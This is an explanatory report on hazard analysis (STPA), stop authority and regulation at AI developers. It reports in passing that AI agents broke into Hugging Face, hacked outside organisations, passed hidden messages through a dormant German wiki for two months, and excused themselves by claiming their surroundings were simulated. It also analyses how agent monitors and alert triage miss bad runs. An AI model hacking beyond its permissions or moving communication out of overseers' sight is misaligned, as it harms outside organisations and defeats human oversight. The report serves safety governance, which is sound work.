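Some faults in a hazard analysis are visible in its wording. "The agent behaves unsafely" is too vague to show what must be prevented, and "the grader fails" is a cause rather than a hazard. An unsafe control action without a context, such as "the lead approves the change", cannot lead to a sensible requirement, since the lead has to approve some changes. Leveson and Thomas advise against listing more than about seven to ten hazards, because a longer list is hard to review and usually contains too much detail.

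Even the PHASE guideline includes a poorly worded hazard. Its practice example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and one of the hazards it lists is "The judge misuses the system". By the handbook's standards, this is too vague and blames one part of the system. A better version would describe the state to prevent, such as a court sentencing someone using a prediction made from incorrect data.

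Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in the last step is to list single causes, such as "poor communication" or "monitor failure", instead of writing loss scenarios. The analysis then becomes little more than a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and combinations of causes are easy to miss. Single causes can also be too vague to act on, since "poor communication" could describe almost any company. A manager can change something more specific, such as "no procedure requires the reward team to ask about blocked tasks".

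Other faults are harder to see in the finished document. The analysts may have removed entries because a safeguard already existed, left out losses to outsiders, or interviewed only managers. They may have started after the company announced the change, when any serious finding would be unwelcome. A reader can check for some of these faults by asking which findings altered the plan, who owns each requirement, and when someone last ran its test.

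## How well does such an analysis find hazards?

A hazard analysis can be clearly worded and assign an owner to every requirement, yet still miss the hazard that causes the next accident. Measuring how often that happens requires comparing the hazards analysts listed in advance with what later went wrong, and doing the same for a rival method. None of the tests closest to AI development makes this full comparison.

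### Three AI systems

Rismani and colleagues developed PHASE by applying STPA to three systems. Two were still in development: a Dutch model to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, and a Canadian program to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas without human approval. The third case covered text-to-image generators, which some artists use to make storyboards. The researchers chose systems that used different kinds of model and whose developers they could work with closely.

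The lead author carried out all three analyses, with very different amounts of information. For the sepsis model, she had a preliminary meeting with the developers and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin system, she met two researchers every month for eight months. The analysis of the image generators drew on eight interviews and a workshop of 15 people. The analyses produced three control diagrams for each system. One diagram showed that a responsible-AI analyst's requirements reached the data scientists through a product manager, but the data scientists had no line of feedback to the analyst. The researchers suggested that the company might need someone to approve data quality.

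The lead author checked the results by comparing the hazards with published research and consulting experts. These checks can catch a hazard that was listed by mistake, but are much less likely to reveal one that was missed. The comparison with published research also works against new discoveries, because a hazard that nobody has described before will have no support in the literature. The study had no comparison group, and it did not follow the systems to see which hazards later caused harm. None of the three systems was an agent of the kind that broke into Hugging Face.

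In related work on image generators, the researchers compared STPA with FMEA and judged STPA more structured and better at finding hazards that come from how a company organises development. AI practitioners they consulted liked that STPA starts from harms and maps complicated systems, though the researchers thought its vocabulary was hard for such staff to use. These opinions affect whether companies adopt STPA, but they don't show how many hazards it misses.

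### Google's outages

Google has used STPA on its own software for several years. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot in which two Google engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If part-time meant half their hours, the pilot took about 800 hours, or 200 for each of four incidents. That would be little work for a company whose outages can affect millions of people.

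The word "likely" is the weak point, because engineers who know how a service failed can find the cause more easily than engineers who study the service before it fails. The result would be much stronger if the two engineers had not known about the incidents, and if colleagues had spent the same time on Google's usual reviews and found less.

An article by Google's engineers, published by the computing association USENIX, better illustrates what the method finds. One of Google's programs reduces the computing resources reserved for a service that uses less than its share. In 2021 the program received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a reservation far below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could stop a mistaken cut, but the software sent no warning of this one. The cut caused a significant outage when it took effect.

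Engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated reservations but much less to how it received data on each service's usage. STPA has analysts examine both, and Google's engineers say they keep finding that people understand the feedback less well than the control actions. OpenAI had a similar weakness in July 2026, when the leaders who handled the compromised package service did not know about the message board.

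Google's engineers say they have found hundreds of loss scenarios through analyses that each took "engineer-weeks" of work. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, adds that STPA has prevented major incidents and caught design flaws that traditional methods missed. Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA for Software Workshop*, report that one of the presenters of a 2026 training workshop had applied STPA and CAST to dozens of critical systems over five years.

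Five years of use suggests that some experienced engineers find the method worth their time. But the accounts of its use come from people who teach it, and the number of scenarios found does not show how many outages the analysts prevented. With 300 scenarios, they prevented three outages if one scenario in 100 would have led to an outage, and 100 if one in three would have.

### NASA's technical authority

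The closest precedent for analysing an organisation comes from NASA. After the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, investigators found that the shuttle's safety programme was not independent of the manager who ran the flights. NASA responded by creating an independent technical authority under its Chief Engineer. Experts known as warrant holders would approve technical requirements and any exceptions to them, and the flight programmes would not control the warrant holders' funding.

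NASA analysed the risks of this new structure, and so did a group at MIT that included Leveson, without seeing NASA's results. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) compares the two analyses.

| | NASA's analysis | MIT's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Risk experts interviewed staff and held meetings | Analysts traced each safety requirement to the people responsible, then applied the four questions of STPA |
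| Scope | The new authority | The new authority, plus the head of NASA, Congress and the White House |
| Causes of each risk | Not examined | Examined |
| Risks found | About 100 | About 250, including all of NASA's |

The tracing exercise alone revealed several gaps. Engineers had to raise safety concerns through the warrant holders, but NASA had given them no way to complain about the warrant holders themselves. Nobody had the job of making sure that managers were trained to use hazard analyses. Two offices shared the work of setting technical standards without clearly dividing it, so each could assume the other had done it. Similar gaps are common between teams at AI companies, so the NASA analysis is better evidence than the analysis of Google's software for how well the method would work on an AI developer.

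The difference between the MIT group's 250 risks and NASA's 100 is harder to interpret. Leveson attributes a small part of it to the wider scope, and says there is no way to tell whether NASA's experts missed the other risks or considered and dropped them. NASA also had a narrower aim, to decide what an upcoming review should cover. And the MIT group listed risks separately for each person's duties, although many were closely related, so its total may count the same problem more than once.

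To make its list usable, the MIT group then sorted the risks into immediate concerns, such as whether staff supported the new authority; longer-term concerns, such as finding successors to the warrant holders; and matters that ordinary inspections could handle. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) linked about 75% of the risks to variables in a computer simulation of NASA. They rated each of these risks as low, medium or high according to how much its variable changed when they altered their assumptions.

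They ran the simulation 200 times, varying the assumptions about the authority by up to 30%. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In the others, it gained credibility quickly and then collapsed. In the simulation, the number of problems under investigation gave an earlier warning than a build-up of exceptions to the requirements, which became noticeable only once risk was already rising fast.

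These findings are about a model of NASA, and the group acknowledged that it still had to test the warning signs on the real organisation. It had little chance to do so. Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007) noted in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* that NASA was changing so fast that their models, based on a plan from March 2005, already needed updating. In 2006 NASA was moving the authority from individual warrant holders to its existing engineering departments. The warrant-holder structure did not last long enough for anyone to see which of the 250 risks would come true.

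### Comparisons with older methods

The NASA study is unusual because two groups analysed the same organisation independently. Other claims that STPA does better are harder to assess. Leveson and Thomas write in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA "turned out to be much less costly" than traditional methods, but they created or helped to develop it, and skill with a method affects how long an analysis takes.

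*Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors* (Stringfellow, 2010) presents two methods for studying human and organisational causes, both based on Leveson's theory. One analyses past accidents and the other looks for future hazards. The thesis compares the accident method with three established methods. It demonstrates that analysts can apply the hazard method to several kinds of system, but does not compare it with other methods. The hazard method is also harder to test, because the analyst has no known accident to work from.

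A fair comparison needs teams of similar skill with the same hours and information, and a better measure than the length of the list. The MIT group would have had the longer list even if every additional risk had been trivial, though its members thought most of the risks were important.

### What AI developers use

Mylius argues that the leading AI companies' safety frameworks describe no systematic way of finding hazards. Some mention workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasts, but they tie their safeguards to capability thresholds. A company can follow such a framework carefully and never discover that its reward team and its task team do not talk to each other, because that hazard does not arise from a model's capabilities.

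NASA's own analysis also relied on interviews and meetings with experts. If the MIT group's additional risks were real and NASA missed them, AI companies that rely on workshops are probably missing many as well. Because the NASA result is uncertain, so is any estimate of what AI companies would gain from STPA.

Mylius wrote in September 2025 about what the frameworks said, which is weaker evidence of what staff did. For example, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published one of the frameworks that Mylius criticises, while engineers elsewhere in the company were using STPA to prevent outages.

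The frameworks have also changed since then. OpenAI's May 2026 framework covers loss of control and incident response, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February. Neither change adds a method for finding hazards. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require structured safety documentation makes Mylius's criticism more important, because such documentation can address only the hazards its writers thought of.

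Mylius recommends STPA as a supplement to thresholds and evaluations, and cites earlier work on STPA, including a 2025 paper by Ayvali that applies it to AI development more broadly. Mylius's demonstration lists 18 hazards in a published scenario and follows one in detail. It shows that an analyst can use the method on a leading developer's systems. Mylius claims only that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis "may" miss.

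### Objections to the method

STPA gives no probabilities, and a company with limited staff needs them. Suppose two faults could each lead to a break-in, one arising in one training run in 10 and the other in one in 10,000. STPA would list both without showing which is more common. Leaving out probabilities does avoid guesswork, and a manager may ignore a real danger because someone guessed its probability at one in a million. That justifies leaving them out while searching for hazards but not afterwards, because once analysts have described the conditions that make an action unsafe, staff can often count how often those conditions arise. Anthropic did this when it investigated Mythos 5's excuse that its surroundings were simulated.

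The results also depend on who does the analysis. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge this and add that analysts can use the method's flexibility to leave out the social causes the method is meant to reveal. They propose having different analysts repeat the work and compare lists, which may catch some of what one analyst leaves out.

Comparing lists can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards everybody missed. Suppose one team finds 60 hazards and another finds 50, with 30 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it was just as likely to find any other hazard, its 50 are about half of the total, so there are about 100. Together the teams found 80, so they missed about 20.

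This estimate is usually too low, because some hazards are obvious to everyone and others are hard for anyone to see. In the NASA study, the MIT group found every risk on NASA's list, so the estimate would put the total at the 250 risks the MIT group found. The overlap more likely means that both groups found the obvious risks.

The most important hazard can be easy to miss in a long list. The MIT group's sorting into three categories is a practical way to deal with this, and Google's engineers make quick repairs first and schedule larger ones through normal planning. But the MIT group's ratings came from a simulation that took a great deal of effort and expertise to build and didn't cover a quarter of the risks. Most companies would have to rank the list by judgement, so the results would again depend on the analyst.

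AI development also changes quickly, and an analysis can go out of date before anyone acts on it. An analysis of rules and responsibilities may stay current for longer, because these usually change more slowly than models do, but the NASA structure that the MIT group studied was being replaced within about a year. Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* says the company is adapting "pure" STPA to make it more practical for commercial software. A quicker version may be the only one that can keep up with AI development, though it could lose some of the thoroughness that justifies using the method.

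Rismani and colleagues also point out that STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, which fits joint decisions and personal influence badly. If an engineer softens a warning to stay on good terms with a manager, the diagram still shows a working line of feedback between them. Analysts can identify some of these influences when they look for causes. The MIT group, for example, listed pressure from the flight programme, lack of support from management and too little time among the reasons a warrant holder might approve an unsafe exception.

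### When the sponsor controls the evidence

The company that commissions an analysis usually decides which documents and people the analysts see. The technical authority's programme helped to pay for the MIT group's research. The group still criticised the programme's design and extended its analysis to NASA's head and the White House, so funding from the organisation under study does not always prevent criticism. NASA, however, had just lost a shuttle and had asked for the review.

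Missing information can damage an analysis more than a friendly sponsor can. Leveson's book also discusses Vioxx, a painkiller that the drug company Merck withdrew in 2004 over a suspected heart risk. When Merck published the results of a large trial in 2000, it included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking the drug. Merck argued that the other three happened after the trial had ended, and reported them to the US drug regulator that October. An analyst working from the published results would have drawn a feedback line from the trial to doctors and assumed that the feedback was complete. Lawsuits later revealed many of the industry's questionable practices.

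Analysts can partly protect themselves by stating what they asked for and did not receive, as METR and Redwood Research did when they explained that their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards. But they cannot make a company ask for an analysis, and Rismani and colleagues point out that STPA needs a company that already values safety and will pay for it. This also biases the evidence in the method's favour, since the organisations that try it may be better than most at acting on its findings.

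### Letting language models draft the analysis

Mylius suggests that a systematic method would let language models do more of the analysis, leaving less for human experts. The four questions about each control action suit this well because a program can repeat them for hundreds of actions. For a company with 200 control actions, a model could draft answers to all 800 questions in the time a team needs to answer a few.

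That is a prediction about what models could do, and it does not address the harder parts of the job. In the reward example, the hazard depended on blocked tasks that the reward team did not know about. The team's documents would not have mentioned those tasks, so a model that read only those documents could have produced a convincing table that seemed complete but omitted them. Google describes STPA as a human-driven process that prompts people to question a system's goals and possible losses.

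A model may also miss hazards. If it wrongly reported no hazard in 5% of 800 answers, 40 answers would be wrong, and a tired reviewer would find a missing hazard harder to spot than a false one. METR and Redwood Research had this kind of trouble with the AI agents that helped them analyse the Hugging Face break-in. It would be sensible for people and a model to draft their lists separately before comparing them, so that the team is less likely to repeat the model's omissions.

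### The missing experiment

The most useful experiment would compare STPA with the expert workshops that AI companies already hold. A company could take 40 planned changes to its training or evaluations and randomly assign each to one method. Both groups of analysts would get the same hours, documents and access to staff.

Serious incidents are too rare to use as the outcome measure. If 10% of changes normally led to one and STPA halved that, the company would expect two incidents in 20 changes without STPA and one in 20 changes with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would need more than 400 changes in each group to be likely to detect the effect. A better measure is the share of all serious faults, including near misses, that analysts had listed before the change. Assessors who do not know which method produced a list would decide whether it contained each fault.

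A hazard that a company fixes will never cause trouble, so a count of hazards that did would leave out the analysts' best findings. To check whether a fixed hazard was real, the company would have to keep a copy of the original plan and test it in isolation. It should also record how many hours staff spent on false leads and which findings changed a plan, since a correct warning only helps if someone acts on it.

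A cheaper version could use past incidents. The company would give outside analysts only the documents that existed before an incident, assign each analyst to one of the two methods, and see which group identified the conditions that led to it. The company would have to choose incidents it had never made public, because analysts who had read about the Hugging Face incident, for example, would already know to look for a message board.

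## Who inside a company should be able to stop work?

A hazard analysis can show in advance when a training run or test should stop, but somebody needs the authority to stop it. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that an evaluation could continue, and OpenAI has not said who had the authority to decide. A company can give that authority to the manager in charge of the work, a separate safety group, or every employee.

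### The manager, the safety group or anyone at all

The manager usually understands the work best. A research lead may quickly see whether an odd log entry comes from a broken tool or from an agent exploring the network, and can end a run without convincing anyone. But the lead has promised results by a deadline, and outsiders would bear much of the harm from a mistake. Uber's head of operations had this conflict, running the road tests while also handling a safety manager's duties. After months on a project, even a careful manager can easily believe the harmless explanation of a warning.

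A safety group has no launch to protect, and it can connect warnings from several teams. But it knows less about each project, and if it stops runs for reasons that researchers consider silly, they will avoid telling it about borderline cases. It may also lack power, like the ethics workers who could persuade product managers but not overrule them. Its independence depends partly on who funds it, which is why NASA planned to keep its technical authority's funding out of the flight programmes' control.

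Ordinary employees are often the first to see trouble. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) studied US aircraft carriers and found that even the lowest-ranking sailors on the flight deck could suspend flying without asking a superior, and had a duty to do so if they saw danger. The navy did not punish sailors who turned out to be wrong.

Dangers on a flight deck are often easy to see, but an engineer reading one log may see only part of the problem. Some employees will also keep quiet because they fear losing their jobs. When everyone is allowed to stop work, each person can assume that somebody better informed will do it.

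Needless stops are a smaller problem than managers may fear. If each of 2,000 employees wrongly stopped something once every ten years, the company would have 200 needless stops a year, or about four a week. It could tolerate that if each one stopped a single run for a few hours, but not if each one halted all research until the executives met.

A company does not have to choose only one of these groups, because stopping and restarting are different decisions. Training software saves copies of the model along the way, so a short pause is usually easy to reverse, and many people can safely have the power to order one. Restarting requires an understanding of what went wrong, which OpenAI lacked on 7 July. It makes sense to require both the manager and the safety group to agree to a restart. Live services need a different rule, because switching off a model that a hospital relies on could hurt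 someone.

### The three-lines model

Banks and other large companies often divide such duties using the three-lines model. In an AI company, the teams that build and run models would manage the risks of their own work, risk specialists would set rules and challenge those teams, and internal auditors would check both. Governance researcher Jonas Schuett applies the model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). His *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) explains that internal auditors assess whether a company's risk management, controls and governance are adequate and effective, and give the board assurance about them.

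Auditors would not normally stop a run. They might pick 50 past alerts and check who made each decision, how long it took and whether the recorded reason was sound. Auditors reviewing the 27 June alert would have asked who decided to let the evaluation continue.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines the practical choices. Auditors need to look beyond tests of individual models, since a model can pass its tests while the rules for responding to alerts are disorganised. Without access to technical information, they can confirm little more than that the right documents exist. Outside auditors are more independent than employees, but using them exposes the company's secrets to more people. Frequent audits slow the work, while the findings of infrequent ones are out of date because the company has since changed.

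The usual criticism of the three lines of defense model is that it multiplies committees. Adding reviewers can let more faults through if each relies on the others to catch them. For example, one careful reviewer might catch 80% of serious faults, while three who each catch only 30% would together catch about 66%, even if their mistakes were unrelated. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* cites research on the difficulty of coordinating the lines and a proposal by Arndorfer and Minto to give financial institutions a fourth line.

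Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on individuals who can recognise bad practice. The three lines model also only partly settles who can stop work, because a company could have all three lines and still have nobody on duty at night who is allowed to end a run.

### Arrangements at three developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describe who makes safety decisions. Google's update on its AI responsibility work (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* give more detail.

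| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several teams | Internal experts, who write a Risk Report that other staff criticise | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the group's advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Launch Review forum, for model releases |
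| Who oversees the decision | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | A council of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors complements the forum, but Google does not specify its power over releases |
| How staff report problems | Staff can escalate a possible incident, which a response plan then covers | Staff can report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to a choice of recipients | Google mentions escalation procedures without describing them |

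OpenAI's advisory group can recommend a stop but cannot impose one. Around the time of the April 2025 framework, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported that the group's leaders served rotating one-year terms. Rotation brings in fresh views, but a leader who will soon return to an ordinary job may hesitate to annoy executives.

The board committee is more independent. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Zico Kolter chairs the committee, which governs safety and security practices across the company. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, stresses that OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. If they do, they cannot let a dangerous run continue just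 to avoid losing sales.

OpenAI's reporting lines below the board changed in the summer of 2026. In July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. In August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

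Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. A shared head can still combine their findings. The merger with research is more worrying, because a disagreement about a run might go to a vice-president who is also responsible for research results, but the safety staff may learn about new work sooner.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions together with the chief executive, whose job includes keeping the company competitive. If both must agree, the officer has a veto, but the procedure for approving a Risk Report does not cover a disagreement between them. The board and the Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, normally receive the decision after the two have made it, but they must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models being just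 as risky.

The officer's power has also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of the policy created the post alongside the commitment to pause that Anthropic has since dropped. The officer now has to justify a stop by judgement instead of pointing to a fixed rule.

Anthropic has the most detailed published process for reporting breaches. Reports go to the officer and to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and a board member can receive complaints about the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate every report, protect the people who make reports and update the board every quarter. It shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, which gives more people a chance to object. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust gained the power in April 2026 to request outside reviews of these Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

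These checks are mostly too slow to stop a run. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and may start using a model internally between them. The company then considers in its next report whether that decision was reasonable.

Google's framework has one paragraph on governance, which says that responsibilities are clearly defined at every level but doesn't name who holds them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the section "thin". The Launch Review forum covers releases. For dangers such as help with cyberattacks, Google requires safeguards on a model's use only before external release. When the danger comes from AI that does AI research or has goals of its own, Google requires them for some high-risk internal uses. Google may have precise internal rules on who can stop a run, but outsiders can't check.

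### Which of these powers have been used?

The best evidence that a written rule can stop work is still OpenAI's delay of Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding behind the delay a day after OpenAI reached it. The company kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

The delay shows that OpenAI's leadership will sometimes interrupt its most ambitious work for weeks. But the company has not said whether the advisory group recommended the delay or whether any executive opposed it, so it remains largely unclear whether anyone could have forced the leadership to stop.

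Anthropic has shown that it can find small breaches of its own policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It concluded that the risk was minimal and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. That argument is fair, but the company still responded to a missed deadline by loosening the rule. Anthropic now also plans a roughly annual outside review, but only of whether it followed its main procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a report without assessing whether they should have approved it.

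None of the three companies' policies gives an example of a safety officer or board committee blocking something the chief executive wanted to do. These powers remain largely untested until that happens publicly.

### The arithmetic of a stop rule

At a large developer, whoever can stop work usually relies on alerts to know when to do so. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents a day and 10 of those runs are bad. Its monitor catches 95% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

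| | Runs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Sound | 9,990 | 99.9 | 9,890.1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 109.4 | 9,890.6 |

The monitor sends staff about 109 alerts a day, of which 9 or 10 are real. Most are false, even though the monitor seems accurate, because good runs are far more common than bad ones.

If each alert takes half an hour to investigate, the day's alerts take about 55 hours, a full working day for seven people. Two people would have less than nine minutes for each alert. They would soon learn that most are harmless and be tempted to dismiss them unread. If they dismiss half of the real alerts, the company stops fewer than five of the ten bad runs.

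One remedy is to pause every flagged run unless somebody can show it is safe, as OpenAI now expects for its most serious alerts. In the example, this interrupts about 100 sound runs a day. If each interruption costs $100 in idle computers and lost time, the rule costs $10,000 a day. If it also stops the five bad runs that staff would otherwise have let through, that is about $2,000 for each bad run stopped.

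Whether the rule is worth its cost depends on how much harm a bad run does. Most bad runs may be petty cheating. But if one in 1,000 leads to a break-in that costs $10 million, the average harm is $10,000 per bad run, and the rule saves five times what it costs. If only one in 10,000 does, the average harm is $1,000, and the rule costs twice what it saves.

The rule does not help if staff clear alerts as carelessly as they used to dismiss them. A company can require a written reason for each clearance and occasionally plant a recording of a known bad run among the alerts. If staff clear 3 of 20 planted runs and cannot tell which are planted, they are probably clearing a similar share of real bad runs.

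Reducing false alarms also helps. Suppose a second automated check examines the 109 alerts, keeps 95% of the real ones and removes 90% of the false ones. Staff then see about 19 alerts, nearly half of them real, and can investigate all of them properly in under ten hours. However, the two checks together miss about one bad run a day instead of one every two days. OpenAI's current monitor also works in stages, with detectors that use little compute passing suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more.

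Real alert rates can be far lower than in the example. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of agent runs over five months without any alerts at the highest severity. If the monitor had wrongly given that rating to 1% of runs, even ten million runs would have produced 100,000 such alerts. But OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many bad runs the monitor missed in real use, so the absence of these alerts may mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed the bad runs.

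Who can clear an alert matters as much as the default. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a task a customer has given Astra, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's service for developers stops. The ChatGPT user knows what the task was for but also wants it finished, like a manager with a deadline. OpenAI concedes that these safeguards will sometimes stop legitimate work, including work to defend computers against attack.

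OpenAI applied the same principle on a large scale after the Hugging Face break-in. It paused its leading models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each type of work before letting it resume. When it moved Astra's paused work to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment research. This reduces the disruption that a broad pause causes to work meant to make models safer.

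### Can a company measure its safety culture?

People with the power to stop work may never use it. Whether they do depends partly on safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that shape how staff respond to danger. A company that wants to judge its safety culture before an accident needs a way to measure it.

Surveys can show whether staff feel able to speak, especially if the questions are about events instead of attitudes. "Did you keep a safety concern to yourself in the past year?" is a better question than "Do you value safety?" Comparing teams may also reveal a manager whom people are afraid to contradict. But managers can tell staff which answers they hope to see, and people who fear being identified may answer falsely or not at all. Suppose 600 of 1,000 employees reply and 90% of them say they would feel comfortable stopping a run. If only half of the other 400 feel that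 way, the figure for all employees is 74%.

A near miss is an event that could have caused a loss but did not, such as an agent that reached a forbidden network and did nothing there. Reports of near misses show where safeguards are weak before anyone gets hurt. But the number of reports is hard to interpret, because it rises both when work becomes more dangerous and when people report more honestly. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson found that better-led hospital nursing teams had higher recorded rates of drug errors, apparently because their members were more willing to report them.

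A manager whose bonus depends on keeping the number of reports low will discourage them, and one with a quota will collect trivial ones. A better measure is the share of serious problems that an employee reported before an alarm or an outsider revealed them, though an independent person would still need to decide which problems count. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board are similarly hard to interpret, since a quarter without reports could mean that nobody broke the policy or that nobody dared to say so.

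Time to escalation is the time between someone first noticing a problem and a person with authority learning of it. For the message board at OpenAI, it was at least about 40 days. A company can make this time look shorter by measuring from the formal report instead of from when someone first noticed the problem. It can also hide slow cases by publishing the median, which is ten minutes if 99 warnings reach a decision-maker in ten minutes and one takes 40 days. The slowest cases deserve separate attention, as does the time between the decision-maker learning of the problem and the work stopping.

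Studies of highly reliable organisations suggest what to look for in these figures. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) described organisations whose staff treat a near miss as a sign of danger, not as proof that the safeguards work. These organisations also let whoever knows most about a problem make the decisions, regardless of rank. But this research concentrated on organisations already thought to be reliable, and some that had accidents may have had the same habits. Dulac and colleagues also objected that the systems studied may have been easier to keep safe.

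An AI company could test whether it has these habits by reviewing how it treated the employees who ordered each stop that turned out to be unnecessary. If they later received worse appraisals or less interesting work than comparable colleagues, other employees will have noticed, whatever they say in the survey.

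## What can regulators and outside investigators require and see?

Outsiders learn how an AI company works only from what it volunteers and what the law makes it disclose. A company that surveys its staff about safety, for example, can keep the answers private. The European Union, California and New York have recently begun to regulate how the largest AI developers work, as well as what their models can do.

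### What the law asks of a company's process

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers can meet the duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the text of the part on process.

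A company that signs the code must write a framework describing who is responsible for assessing and reducing risks. It must also record its key safety decisions, and the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, can ask for that record. If OpenAI's decision to let an evaluation continue on 27 June 2026 counted as a key decision, the AI Office could ask who made it.

The code's rules on risk culture are less strict. They list signs of a healthy culture, such as staff who can challenge decisions, anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against anyone who takes a well-founded concern to the authorities. The list joins its items with "and/or", so a company can cite some and omit others. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code, shows how a developer might document its responsibilities, resources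 and culture.

Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. The first report covers what happened and what the company is doing about it. A root-cause analysis follows, and the final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

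These deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. In one such case, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI's agents spent two months passing messages through a dormant German-language wiki, in about 18,000 posts, and outside researchers discovered it. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September 2026 and filed a report, but the European Commission would not say when OpenAI filed it. Nobody has shown any measurable harm, so it is unclear whether any of the four deadlines applied.

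California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes their internal governance and how they manage risks from their own use of a model. They must also give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. The law forbids retaliation against employees who warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers of a catastrophic danger. It protects only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and it does not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected warnings.

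New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as California |
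| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days after the company becomes aware | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

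For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the largest European fine would be $600 million, 600 times the maximum fine in California. The state fines are small compared with the cost of delaying a model, so the duty to publish probably influences companies more than the fines do.

The EU has only just begun to use its powers over AI companies. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the companies' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring after their agents hacked outside organisations. It had found the documents the companies volunteered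 insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

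A regulator also needs staff who can understand the answers it receives. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 staff. They warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

### Models that are never released

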